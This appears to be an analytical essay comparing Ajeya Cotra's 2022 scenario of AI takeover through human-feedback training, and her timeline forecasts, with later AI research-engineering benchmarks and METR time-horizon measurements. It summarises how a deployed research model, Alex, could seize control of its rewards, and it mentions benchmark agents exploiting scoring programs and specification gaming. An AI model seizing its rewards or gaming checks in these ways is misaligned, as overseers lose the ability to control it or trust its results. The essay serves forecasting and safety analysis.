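# The pace of AI research automation compared with the 2022 scenario of AI takeover through human-feedback training

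## What the 2022 scenario said about when AI would automate research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making better AI models: having ideas, writing code, running experiments, training models and evaluating the results. Human researchers do this work with growing help from AI models. If AI came to do most of it, each generation of models could speed up the development of the next, and people would have much less time to see what was coming and respond. Much AI forecasting is therefore about when AI will automate its own research.

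Two texts from the summer of 2022 are specific enough to check against what has happened since. In July, Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. It describes a company that trains a model to do scientific research, releases many copies of it and loses control of them. The essay is mostly an argument for why such a model would seize power, but the story includes a timetable. In early August, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave probabilities for particular years. The timetable and the probabilities differ by more than a decade, so anyone who asks whether AI is "ahead of" the 2022 scenario has to choose which one to compare events with.

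### Magma and Alex

In the scenario, a fictional company called Magma wants its model, Alex, to do remote research work in chip design, biotechnology, materials, energy, robotics, software and machine learning itself. For simplicity, Cotra has Alex use a computer as a person does, receiving images of the screen and sending keystrokes. By the end of training, Alex should be able to do anything a scientist can do at a desk, including looking things up, writing to colleagues, joining calls, using design and mathematics software, programming, and training other models.

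Magma trains Alex in three stages. Alex first learns to predict what comes next in large collections of text, video and other data. It then learns to imitate people, for instance from screen captures and keystroke logs of Magma's employees, until it behaves roughly as a person would at a computer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, Alex attempts tasks through long sequences of actions, some of which earn a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to collect more reward over the whole attempt. Magma's engineers choose a wide range of hard tasks so that Alex's skills carry over to the unfamiliar problems scientists meet in their daily work.

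Cotra named this recipe human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT), which is a little misleading because rewards come from automatic scores as well as human judgement. When Alex writes software, its reward may depend on how efficiently the code runs, whether a compiler or a human reviewer finds bugs, and what human evaluators think of the style. When Alex plays a game, the evaluators may simply use the score. Cotra explained in a footnote that she kept "human feedback" in the name because she expected human judgement to be especially important, and because machine-learning researchers disagreed about whether relying on it was dangerous, while many already distrusted fully automatic rewards. A model that learned to program largely from automated tests, with people judging the rest of its work, therefore still fits her description. She treated training on automatic rewards alone as a different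 route.

None of the three stages was new in 2022. OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 through prediction. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, had learned by imitation before moving on to reinforcement learning, and several language models had learned to follow instructions through training on human ratings. Alex differed from these systems in the size of its model, the amount and quality of its data, and the variety and difficulty of its tasks. Cotra thought that a team with an untrained network of the right design, enough computing power and enough money for human evaluators could have started right away. This made a short timetable imaginable, because the scenario required no scientific discovery first. She acknowledged that the recipe could fail because the necessary model might be far too expensive, or because nobody might manage to produce tasks that were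 hard and varied enough.

The scenario rests on three assumptions. The first, "racing forward", is that AI companies train the most powerful models they can and do not pause before those models could defeat humanity. The second, "HFDT scales far", is that larger models trained with HFDT on more and harder tasks eventually advance science and technology on their own, with no change in the basic method. The third, "naive safety effort", is that companies work hard to make their models behave well in everyday situations but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra said she adopted the assumptions about racing and safety as a starting point for discussion, not because she believed them. The scaling assumption matters most for timing, and she called it plausible but did not defend it in the essay.

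Once Alex passes its safety tests, Magma deploys it, perhaps in hundreds of thousands or millions of copies. Each copy reads and writes many times faster than a person. Their work also increases their own numbers and abilities, because more efficient chips let Magma run more copies on the same budget, the money they earn buys more hardware, and their machine-learning research makes each copy cheaper or more capable. Magma's staff understand less and less of what happens in the data centre and end up basing rewards on crude signs such as rising profits. At some point, Cotra argued, Alex would gain more by taking control of the rewards than by earning them, and the copies would take over. The question of when AI would automate research concerns the earlier part of this scenario, in which copies of one model take over research from humans.

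### The dates in the July essay

Cotra's benchmark is transformative AI, meaning AI that speeds up science and technology so much that it brings a qualitatively different future. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 episode of the AXRP podcast, she compared the change to the industrial revolution and said the model behind it need not be a complete artificial general intelligence.

The July essay opens by stating that the world could plausibly develop transformative AI "in the coming 15-30 years", or between 2037 and 2052 counting from publication. Cotra often imagined the story of Alex taking place much sooner, in the late 2020s. She chose this early date partly for convenience, because it left the world little time to change before Alex appeared and let her describe the surroundings as those of 2022. To show that the date was not absurd, she wrote that she saw more than a 5% chance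 of transformative AI within ten years, or by mid-2032. The 5% was a lower bound rather than her estimate, and the probabilities she published within weeks put the chance by that date at between 15% and 22%.

In her scenario, research and economic growth continue at about their 2022 pace until Magma releases Alex. The supply of first-rate scientific talent then rises by orders of magnitude, enough "to pack decades of innovation into months". Within a few years, the world has science-fiction technologies such as self-replicating space probes. In a footnote, she estimates that a civilisation spread across the galaxy would more likely become feasible two to five years after millions of copies are deployed than ten or more years after. All of this assumes that nobody deliberately slows the process down.

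Summaries of the essay tend to omit Cotra's warning that the story was "not my mainline picture". She called it very unlikely in its exact form, and both faster and more abrupt than she expected. In her main view, capabilities improve more slowly and different models specialise in different work. Companies train and release models continuously for many years, with no clear line between a released product and the next training run, and the models that transform research have learned much of what they know on the job. Another footnote says that in this more gradual version, which she considered more plausible overall, Alex's weaker predecessors have already automated parts of R&D, and research is already moving quickly by the time a model as capable as Alex arrives.

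She also thought that the sooner transformative AI arrived, the more likely the change was to happen roughly as the story describes, including its speed.

### The August 2022 update

The August probabilities revised a forecast that Cotra had made in 2020, in a report known as "Bio Anchors", short for biological anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, using several guesses tied to biology, such as the computation a human brain performs. She then projected how much computation AI companies could buy each year and how far improved algorithms would stretch it. Her estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was the year in which companies could afford the training run. She explained on AXRP that this gave her a concrete basis for a median, with reasons to think the real date might be earlier or later.

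In 2022 Cotra summed up the result as roughly a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique that compares several such forecasts, lists the report's best guess as 18% by 2036, with a median of 2090 under conservative inputs and 2040 under aggressive ones. Cotra first shared the report in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she cautioned that its numbers were "very much in flux".

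By August 2022 her central estimate had moved to what had been the aggressive one.

| Chance of transformative AI | Year in the 2020 forecast | Year in the August 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

Cotra's probability that transformative AI would arrive by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. This roughly tripled the odds, from 15:85 to 35:65. She took this to mean that what she had seen and thought through since 2020 was about three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in a world where it does not.

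The most important reason on her list was a change in what she was forecasting. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, scientific research above all. By 2022 she thought it was enough for AI to automate most of the tasks in machine-learning research and engineering, making AI progress many times faster. AI that automates its own development soon produces AI that can automate the rest of science, so the world changes almost as quickly either way. In her deliberately crude example, human researchers would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist, but only one year if they started with AI developers that made the field ten times as fast. Automating one field should also be easier than automating all of them, so a smaller model might be enough.

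The lower bar also removed a requirement that would have taken a lot of computation to meet. In 2020 Cotra had thought that a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, as a person does when learning a new branch of mathematics over some weeks. The obvious way to train that ability is to have the model master one new skill after another. A language model gets feedback about once per second of reading, so if each new skill takes several hours to learn, a single piece of feedback requires thousands of times as much computation. That consideration had led her to forecast later dates. By 2022 she had seen little sign that anyone could train this ability with less computation, but she no longer thought AI research needed it. She thought coding models trained on short tasks could speed up AI research enormously, even if they learned slowly and worked close to what they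 had practised. Efficient learning of new skills would probably come after that.

Programming suited this route because a great deal of code is available to train on, and most of the reasoning behind a program is in some sense visible in the program. By contrast, much of the thinking behind a biology experiment does not appear in the published paper.

Several smaller considerations also shortened Cotra's timeline. She now took seriously the possibility that scaling language models to roughly the size of a brain would be enough by itself. Her 2020 estimate of how much computation a dollar could buy had been too low by a factor of nearly ten. She thought profitable AI products would draw more money into research and speed it up beyond the historical trend. Deep learning had not stalled in the previous two years, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than professional forecasters had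 predicted.

The lower bar drew the sharpest objections from readers. One said that it seems to treat human labour as the main constraint on AI research. Large experiments need a lot of computing power, and the striking benchmark results of 2022 had mostly come from simple, familiar techniques run at enormous scale, so replacing the people would not make the computers faster. Another reader granted that AI could search through small changes to existing methods, but doubted that these would add up to the new kind of learning algorithm that automating the rest of science might require. Neither objection defeats Cotra's definition, because it requires a large increase in the speed of AI progress as well as automated tasks. They do show that AI might do most of the tasks in a laboratory while progress speeds up only somewhat because chips are scarce. Cotra simply assumes the factor of ten in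 her crude example, and most of the later dispute about measurement is over how large that factor is.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 article *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the late date of the 2020 forecast mainly to its underestimate of how fast algorithms would improve, the input on which Cotra said she had spent the least time. She started largely from one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 16 months. She then deliberately assumed slower progress for a transformative model, with gains of around 30% a year. Later estimates for leading models put the gain at about 200% a year. With growth in computing power included, effective computation for training grew about 10.7 times a year, compared with the roughly 3.6 times her inputs had implied. When the analyst John Crox put the newer rates into a later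 version of the model by the researcher Tom Davidson, it gave a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence. The 2020 framework was therefore better than its headline forecast, and the ten years that Cotra took off the median in 2022 were probably too few.

She said the new numbers were uncertain and expected them to be volatile. She acknowledged pressure to change her mind too slowly, since a large revision would make her earlier judgement look worse, and pressure in the other direction, since most of the people around her already believed in short timelines.

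### What the numbers imply if 2026 passes

The August probabilities have an odd shape, which shows up in a small calculation. Suppose that transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2026. The 10% that Cotra placed on the years up to then drops out, and the other 90% has to be scaled up to make a whole. For any later year,

chance by that year, given none by 2026 = (original chance by that year − 10%) ÷ 90%.

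This gives (15 − 10) ÷ 90, or about 5.6%, for 2030; 25 ÷ 90, or about 28%, for 2036; and 40 ÷ 90, or about 44%, for 2040. The chance by 2030 falls to little more than a third of its original 15%, a much larger proportional drop than the fall from 50% to 44% for 2040.

Taken literally, Cotra's figures put ten percentage points of probability on the four and a half years to the end of 2026, five on the next four years, and twenty on the six years after 2030. Readers immediately noticed this strange lull in the late 2020s, which nothing in her reasoning suggests. The 10% figure comes from a passing remark about how her distribution had narrowed, and she seems to have thought harder about 2030 and 2036. One reader proposed 5% by 2026 instead, which would make the chance of transformative AI by 2030, if it had not arrived by the end of 2026, 10 ÷ 95, or about 10.5%. Others thought the 10% mark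 belonged in 2027 or 2028. Cotra did give a reason for the later slowdown, from almost four points a year in the late 2030s to one point a year in the 2040s. She told a reader that spending on AI was rising quickly from a low base and could not do so indefinitely, so if the boom ended without transformative AI, each further year would add less.

The calculation also uses only the fact that the event has not happened yet. A forecaster at the end of 2026 would know much more, including how close AI had come to automating research. A model that fell just short and a model that had made no progress since 2022 would both count as "not yet", but they should move the forecast in opposite directions. The 5.6% therefore follows from what Cotra wrote in 2022 but is a poor guide to what anyone should now believe about 2030.

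### Ahead of what, and behind what

If AI takes over most machine-learning research in 2029, that will match the date in the story but come eleven years before Cotra's median. It would not prove her probabilities wrong, because she gave a 15% chance to the years up to 2030, and events that a careful forecaster rates at 15% should happen about one time in seven. If people still do most of the research when 2031 begins, the story's date will have been too early, but the outcome will fit Cotra's probabilities fairly well, because she placed 85% of them after 2030.

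The scenario and the August probabilities also use different milestones. Alex can do everything a scientist does at a computer, in any field, while the August probabilities refer to a lower standard, automating most of machine-learning research. Cotra reasoned that AI would meet the lower standard first and then build something like Alex, so transformative AI in the August sense would exist for a while before the model in the story did. Her later forecasts use a third milestone. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI R&D by the end of that year. Within about two months, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the software forecasts she had made alongside it were "much too conservative".

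Whatever the date, research in the scenario runs at its ordinary pace right up to deployment, and then decades of innovation arrive in months. Testing this requires knowing how fast research was moving before deployment. If AI tools make researchers noticeably more productive for several years while people remain in charge, the scenario is wrong about this pattern and Cotra's main view is right, however early or late full automation comes. She also expressed that view in August, when a reader asked whether the ability to automate AI development would arrive suddenly. She answered that coding models already helped a little with some parts of the work and would help with increasingly complex parts. She thought this expansion could be rapid, but did not expect a long quiet period followed by a sudden jump.

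A steady speedup in the mid-2020s is therefore mixed evidence for the scenario. It counts against the abrupt story, because research has already sped up before any Alex exists. It also makes an early date more likely, because faster research brings every later milestone closer. Cotra had expected an early arrival and an abrupt one to go together. If research automation turns out to be early and gradual, it will match her story in timing and her main view in pace.

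## Research-engineering benchmarks that set AI agents against human experts

In August 2022, Cotra lowered her bar to automating most of machine-learning research, which made her forecast easier to test. Much of that research is engineering, such as making a training script run faster, making a model's predictions more accurate, or finding out why a run crashed. Researchers can give people and AI systems the same engineering tasks and compare the results. The AI system is usually an agent, a language model that runs in a loop with tools so that it can write code, execute it, read the result and try again.

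To build such an exam, or benchmark, the designers choose a task with a clear goal, fix the time and computing hardware, and write a program or marking scheme that scores the outcome. Then they give human experts the same task on similar terms. This last step is slow and expensive, and many AI benchmarks omit it. Without it, a score of 40% is hard to interpret, since an expert might have scored 20% or 95%.

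### RE-Bench

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published RE-Bench in November 2024. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues wrote seven tasks, which they call environments, and collected eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts.

| Environment | What the participant must do | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning script | Make a script that trains a language model run faster without changing its behaviour | Running time |
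| GPU kernel | Write fast low-level code for a running-total calculation on a graphics processor | Running time |
| Damaged embedding | Repair a language model whose input layer is scrambled | Prediction error |
| Restricted architecture | Build a language model without some standard operations, such as division | Prediction error |
| Scaling law | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one | Quality of the settings and accuracy of the prediction |
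| GPT-2 chatbot | Train a small, old model to answer questions | Share of comparisons won against other models |
| Rust programming | Write prompts and supporting code that help GPT-3.5 solve contest problems | Share of problems solved |

The raw results come in seconds, prediction errors and percentages, so METR puts them on one scale. Every environment begins with a solution that works poorly, and METR has a strong reference solution of its own. The starting solution counts as 0 and the reference as 1:

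normalised score = (result − starting result) ÷ (reference result − starting result).

METR scores running times on a logarithmic scale, so each halving of the time earns the same credit. Suppose a script takes 400 seconds at the start and 100 seconds in the reference solution, which is two halvings. A participant who gets it down to 200 seconds has made one halving and scores 0.5. Participants can also beat the reference, so one who reaches 50 seconds has made three halvings and scores 1.5.

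In the fine-tuning environment, for example, the participant receives a slow script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on new data, and has to make it faster. The participant has to find out which steps take the most time, which might be loading data, moving it between processors or doing the arithmetic of training. They then code each idea for a faster version and run the script to check that it is quicker and still behaves correctly. An expert who has never seen the code may not have made it any faster after the first hour or two. After that, they can use what they have learned. Someone who has found that loading data takes most of the time, for instance, can work on that instead of the arithmetic.

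The results depended on the time allowed. With a total of two hours per environment, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents.

The agents' fourfold lead is less impressive than it sounds, because people start slowly and a ratio easily becomes large when the lower score is close to zero. The 32-hour figure is the total length of separate attempts, not the time any one expert worked, and METR counted only the best attempt. For humans, 32 hours meant four eight-hour attempts, while an agent could divide the same total into many short runs.

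Two weaknesses in the agents could therefore explain why extra time helped people more. Agents might have stopped improving partway through a run, or their repeated runs might have been too similar, while four experts bring different ideas. Two other benchmarks from the same period contain evidence of both weaknesses.

### Kaggle competitions

OpenAI released *MLE-bench* a month before RE-Bench. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) selected its 75 tasks from 5,673 finished competitions on Kaggle, a website where organisations post a dataset and a prediction problem, and teams compete to build the best model. One task is to predict how mRNA vaccines degrade, and another is to decipher ancient scrolls. They estimate that an experienced engineer today would need under two hours to produce a sensible solution to 22 of the tasks, two to ten hours for 38, and longer for the other 15, excluding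 the time models take to train.

Kaggle's leaderboards provided a free comparison with humans. An agent earned a medal if its result would have won one in the original competition. A bronze medal required a place in the top 10% in competitions with at least 1,000 teams, and in the top 40% in those with fewer than 250. Each agent had 24 hours and one graphics processor. It had to train a model to make the predictions and was not allowed to write them from its own knowledge.

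The best agent combined OpenAI's o1-preview model with AIDE, a program designed for Kaggle problems that repeatedly prompts the model to improve its solution. It won a medal in 16.9% of competitions and beat the median human team in 29.4%. A low score on a benchmark like this can result from a poorly suited program as well as a weak model. OpenAI's older GPT-4o, for example, won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose alternatives.

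The comparison with humans is imprecise. Kaggle contestants often have weeks or months, far more time than the agents had, but the agents could use techniques that did not exist when people entered the older competitions. Models may also have seen winning solutions in their training data. To test for this, Chan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of all 75 competitions to make them harder to recognise, and GPT-4o's score fell only from 8.5% to 8.4%.

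The figures on repeated attempts bear on RE-Bench's 32-hour result. When o1-preview had eight attempts at each competition and one medal was enough, its score rose from 16.9% to 34.1%. If all the competitions had been equally hard for it and every attempt independent, the score would have been

1 − (1 − 0.169)⁸ ≈ 77%.

The actual figure is less than half of that, so the agent must have repeatedly succeeded at some competitions and repeatedly failed at others. More attempts could not help much where it lacked a workable approach.

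Letting one run continue for longer helped even less. GPT-4o's medal rate rose from 8.7% after 24 hours to 11.8% after 100, while six separate 24-hour runs brought it to 17.0%. The separate runs had an advantage because a medal in any of them counted, whereas in the 100-hour run AIDE had to pick its own best solution and sometimes picked badly. Chan and colleagues found that agents did well when a familiar method would solve the problem but struggled to debug their code and recover from mistakes. Some ended their own runs by overloading the machine's memory or disk. The agents rarely mentioned how long their code would take, and when Chan and colleagues added a second graphics processor, they found no attempt to use it in the logs they read.

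### Replicating published papers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, OpenAI, April 2025) is closer to research. Agents must reproduce the results of 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning from scratch, without looking at the original code. An expert needs at least several days to reproduce one paper.

A single number such as running time cannot measure how well an agent reproduces a whole paper, so Starace and colleagues wrote a marking scheme for each paper with help from one of its authors. Each scheme is a tree that starts with a broad requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions, and divides it into smaller and smaller ones until each is a pass-or-fail question that an expert could settle in under 15 minutes. The 20 schemes contain 8,316 of these questions, which cover whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether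 the results match the paper's. The score at each branching point is a weighted average of the scores below it, so an agent gets credit for partial work.

Marking one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used another language model as the judge. They checked its marks against human marks using the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The judge scored 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. That is good enough to compare agents whose scores are far apart, but less reliable when the scores are close.

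In the main test, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 21.0%, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 13.2%. Most models tended to stop early, either because they believed they had finished or because they had met a problem they could not solve. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and prompted the models to work in small steps, o1's score rose to 24.4%. Writing plausible code was easier than getting experiments to work, as o1 scored 43.4% on a simpler version of the test that grades only whether the code looks right, without running it.

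Eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning attempted four of the papers. Each paper got three attempts, and only the best continued after a week. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 averaged 26.6%. The comparison somewhat favors the people, because their figure comes from the best of three attempts and o1's from the average of three. The people could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

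The scores over time follow the same pattern as RE-Bench's. o1 was ahead at first, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and people overtook it after about 24 hours. Starace and colleagues suggest that people spent their early hours digesting the paper, while o1 wrote a lot of code quickly and then failed to work out how to improve it. The plateau is direct evidence that agents in late 2024 and early 2025 stopped making progress within a run, and the MLE-bench figures show that their repeated attempts were too similar.

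### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

The agents in those tests are about two years old, so their scores don't show what current models can do. MLE-bench is still in use. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (October 2026) describes it alongside newer Kaggle problems and a benchmark with only seven tasks, drawn from competitions at research conferences. New scores on the older benchmarks call for more caution than the first ones did, because solutions to the Kaggle competitions and code for almost all of the PaperBench papers are online. The MLE-bench and PaperBench teams both warned that later models might have learned from this material.

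METR included RE-Bench in a larger set of tasks that it uses to estimate time horizons, meaning the length of task that a model completes half the time. Most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less. METR added longer ones, but its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, calls even the expanded set nearly saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve so much of it that researchers can no longer use it to compare them. In March, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that 19 software tasks in METR's set would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released the month before, solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

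AI models now usually match or beat the skilled humans tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, according to its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Optimisation here means improving a measurable result, as most RE-Bench environments require. Two years earlier, experts had pulled ahead of the best agents once both had a full working day. The new result covers work with a clear goal. Models still did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

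Testing models against people also becomes harder as tasks get longer. An organisation can pay dozens of experts for a day each, but paying them for a month each costs far more. Cotra noted that the human times for METR's longest tasks are more often estimates than measurements. So human comparisons are becoming scarcer for the tasks that would be most useful for forecasting research automation.

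METR has begun to compare how fast people work with different AI models. In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, the same kind of job as in RE-Bench. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is a large difference between two models released in the same year, but it comes from a single task. Because every participant had an AI model, the study also does not show how much faster they were than people working without one.

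Scores also don't show how a model got its result. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Fable, a recent model, improved the leading solution by changing the network and the way the program uses the graphics processor. Two other recent models, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, could not improve that solution. They worked from an older one instead, and most of their gains came from shortening the training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75. Fable's changes are much closer to what people mean by research, but the leaderboard would record either kind of gain as a faster time. The post's title also attributes "specification gaming" to Fable, which means raising the score in ways the task's designers did not intend.

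### What the scored tasks leave out

An obvious objection to all these benchmarks is that their tasks are short, self-contained and automatically scored, unlike much of research. Chan and colleagues acknowledged in the MLE-bench paper that their competitions come with a clear problem, clean data and a known measure of success. In real AI research, there may be no clear problem statement, and working out what data to use and what to measure is part of the job. They argued that the benchmark still tests many of the central skills, including preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and finding out why a model performs badly. They also thought that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks.

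The reply is right that researchers spend a lot of time on these jobs, and an agent that does them well is useful even if someone else has to choose the problem. But a model can be good at carrying out tasks without being good at deciding which ones are worth doing, and Kaggle competitions don't test that second ability.

PaperBench partly answers the objection. Its tasks take days, the agent never sees the marking scheme, and Starace and colleagues said they wanted to cover a broader range of work than RE-Bench, where most tasks come with a program that gives the agent its exact score. But the researchers who wrote each paper had already made the hardest decisions when they chose the question, found a method that worked and left out whatever did not. An agent replicating their paper therefore knows there is a result to find, unlike a researcher with a new idea.

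An automatic score can also overstate the quality of the work it does cover. Passing tests, for example, is only part of what a software project's maintainers want from new code. According to the title of a March 2026 METR note, linked in METR's progress report, many code changes that pass SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, would not be merged into the real project.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI R&D into four activities: choosing research ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code), running them and analysing the results. They note that current benchmarks mostly measure software engineering and largely neglect the choice of ideas. They also doubt that scores translate directly into productivity, because new tools have to fit into the way people already work. They propose that companies record how researchers spend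 their time, what share of the R&D budget goes to computing and how many researchers they employ. Unlike benchmarks, these figures would track automation as it happens inside a company.

### What a solved benchmark says about Alex

A benchmark like RE-Bench is better for showing that a model is not Alex than for showing that it is. Alex can do anything a scientist does at a desk, so a model that loses to experts over a working day on a well-defined task is not Alex. The leading models lost to experts in November 2024. By November 2026 they usually matched or beat them on coding and optimisation, which removes one clear reason for thinking that Alex is far away. The models could still lack other abilities that Alex needs.

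The way companies train models also limits what passing a benchmark can show. HFDT rewards models using automatic scores and human judgement, and the automatic scores are much cheaper to produce. According to Newsroom America's account of METR's update, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Models should therefore do best on the tasks that are easiest to turn into a benchmark. High scores on tasks that closely resemble the training are weak evidence that a model could, like Alex, handle unfamiliar research problems.

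The results fit Cotra's August 2022 reasoning better than they fit the story of Alex. She expected models to become useful at coding before they could learn new skills efficiently, which roughly matches the strong coding and weaker judgement seen here.

Her August definition, though, also requires AI progress to become many times faster, which a benchmark cannot measure. Suppose that writing and debugging code takes half of a research project's time, and waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next takes the other half. An agent that did all the coding instantly would only double the project's speed. To reach the factor of ten in Cotra's crude example, AI would have to remove 90% of the project's time, including much of the waiting and deciding. RE-Bench gives every participant a machine and a problem that fits into a day, so it cannot show how long a researcher at an AI company waits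 for a large training run, or how often that run turns out to be the wrong one.

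## The length of task that AI can complete, measured from 2019 to 2026

AI agents caught up with experts on RE-Bench after about two years, and most benchmarks stop being useful about as quickly. Scores on different benchmarks are not directly comparable, so a series of them does not provide a record of progress. METR therefore put tasks of every size on a single scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them.

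*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to measure a model's time horizon by how long tasks take people. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The two hours indicate the task's difficulty, and the model usually finishes several times faster. Cotra's 2020 report also used task length, as one input to her estimate of the computation required, whereas Kwa and colleagues measured what existing models could do.

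METR's chart became one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress. A Google DeepMind engineer wrote in 2025 that many people first encountered the case for taking AI seriously through the chart, according to Nathan Witkin's critical article in Transformer, *Against the METR graph*.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The 2025 suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 came from HCAST, METR's collection of problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that take from one minute to about 30 hours. The other seven were the eight-hour environments of RE-Bench. A person needs about nine minutes to find and fix a mistake in the input files of a molecular simulation, and 56 minutes to write a script that converts data from one format to another. One of the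 eight-hour tasks is to rewrite a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs about 30 times faster on a graphics processor.

To get these times, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed more than 800 attempts, or 2,529 hours of work. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If two people take two hours and eight hours, the ordinary average is five hours and the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. Counting only successes excludes almost half the attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, where 286 of 558 succeeded. If METR has no usable human time for a task, an expert or a METR researcher estimates one.

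An AI agent then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and a program scores each attempt as pass or fail. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts new results, reviewers check for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work.

The pass rate falls as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the decline:

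p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t))).

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, p(t) is the model's predicted chance of completing it, h is the model's horizon, and b determines how steeply the chance falls as t increases. METR chooses the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another. For example, each puzzle in a family of 16 similar puzzles counts as a quarter of a task, so the whole family counts as four tasks.

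When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The formula becomes simpler when it is written in odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p(t) ÷ (1 − p(t)) = (h ÷ t)^b.

An 80% chance of success is the same as odds of 4 to 1. Setting the right-hand side to 4 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/b).

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them is about 5.5, so the slope b is ln 4 ÷ ln 5.5, or about 0.81. With that slope, GPT-5 has a just over one in four chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so it fails some tasks far shorter than its 50% horizon and completes some that are far longer.

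Completing two-hour tasks "half the time" could mean that a model reliably completes half of them, or that it has an even chance at each one. Actual results fall between the two, but nearer to the first. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined repeated runs of 26 AI models and found that a model's runs at a task either all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Retrying with the same model therefore helps less than one would hope, as with the Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench.

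### From a few seconds to 27 hours

In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of a little under an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months across 13 models released since 2019. At that rate, it doubles roughly ten times in six years, enough to grow from 2.4 seconds to 50 minutes. A horizon of 2.4 seconds is plausible for GPT-2, the first model in the series, from 2019. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes.

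| METR's estimate published | Model | 50% horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes | original suite |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | original suite |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | original suite |
| February 2026 (corrected in March) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | revised suite |
| November 2026 | best public models | up to 27 hours | new, harder checkable tasks |

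The 2025 paper already suggested that progress had sped up in 2024, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible new doubling time at four months. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that a big expansion of reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that, so he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

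The models were outgrowing the tasks, and METR released a revised suite in January 2026. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total to 228, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). On the new suite, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, as the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* pointed out. An annual growth factor g converts to a doubling time in months like this:

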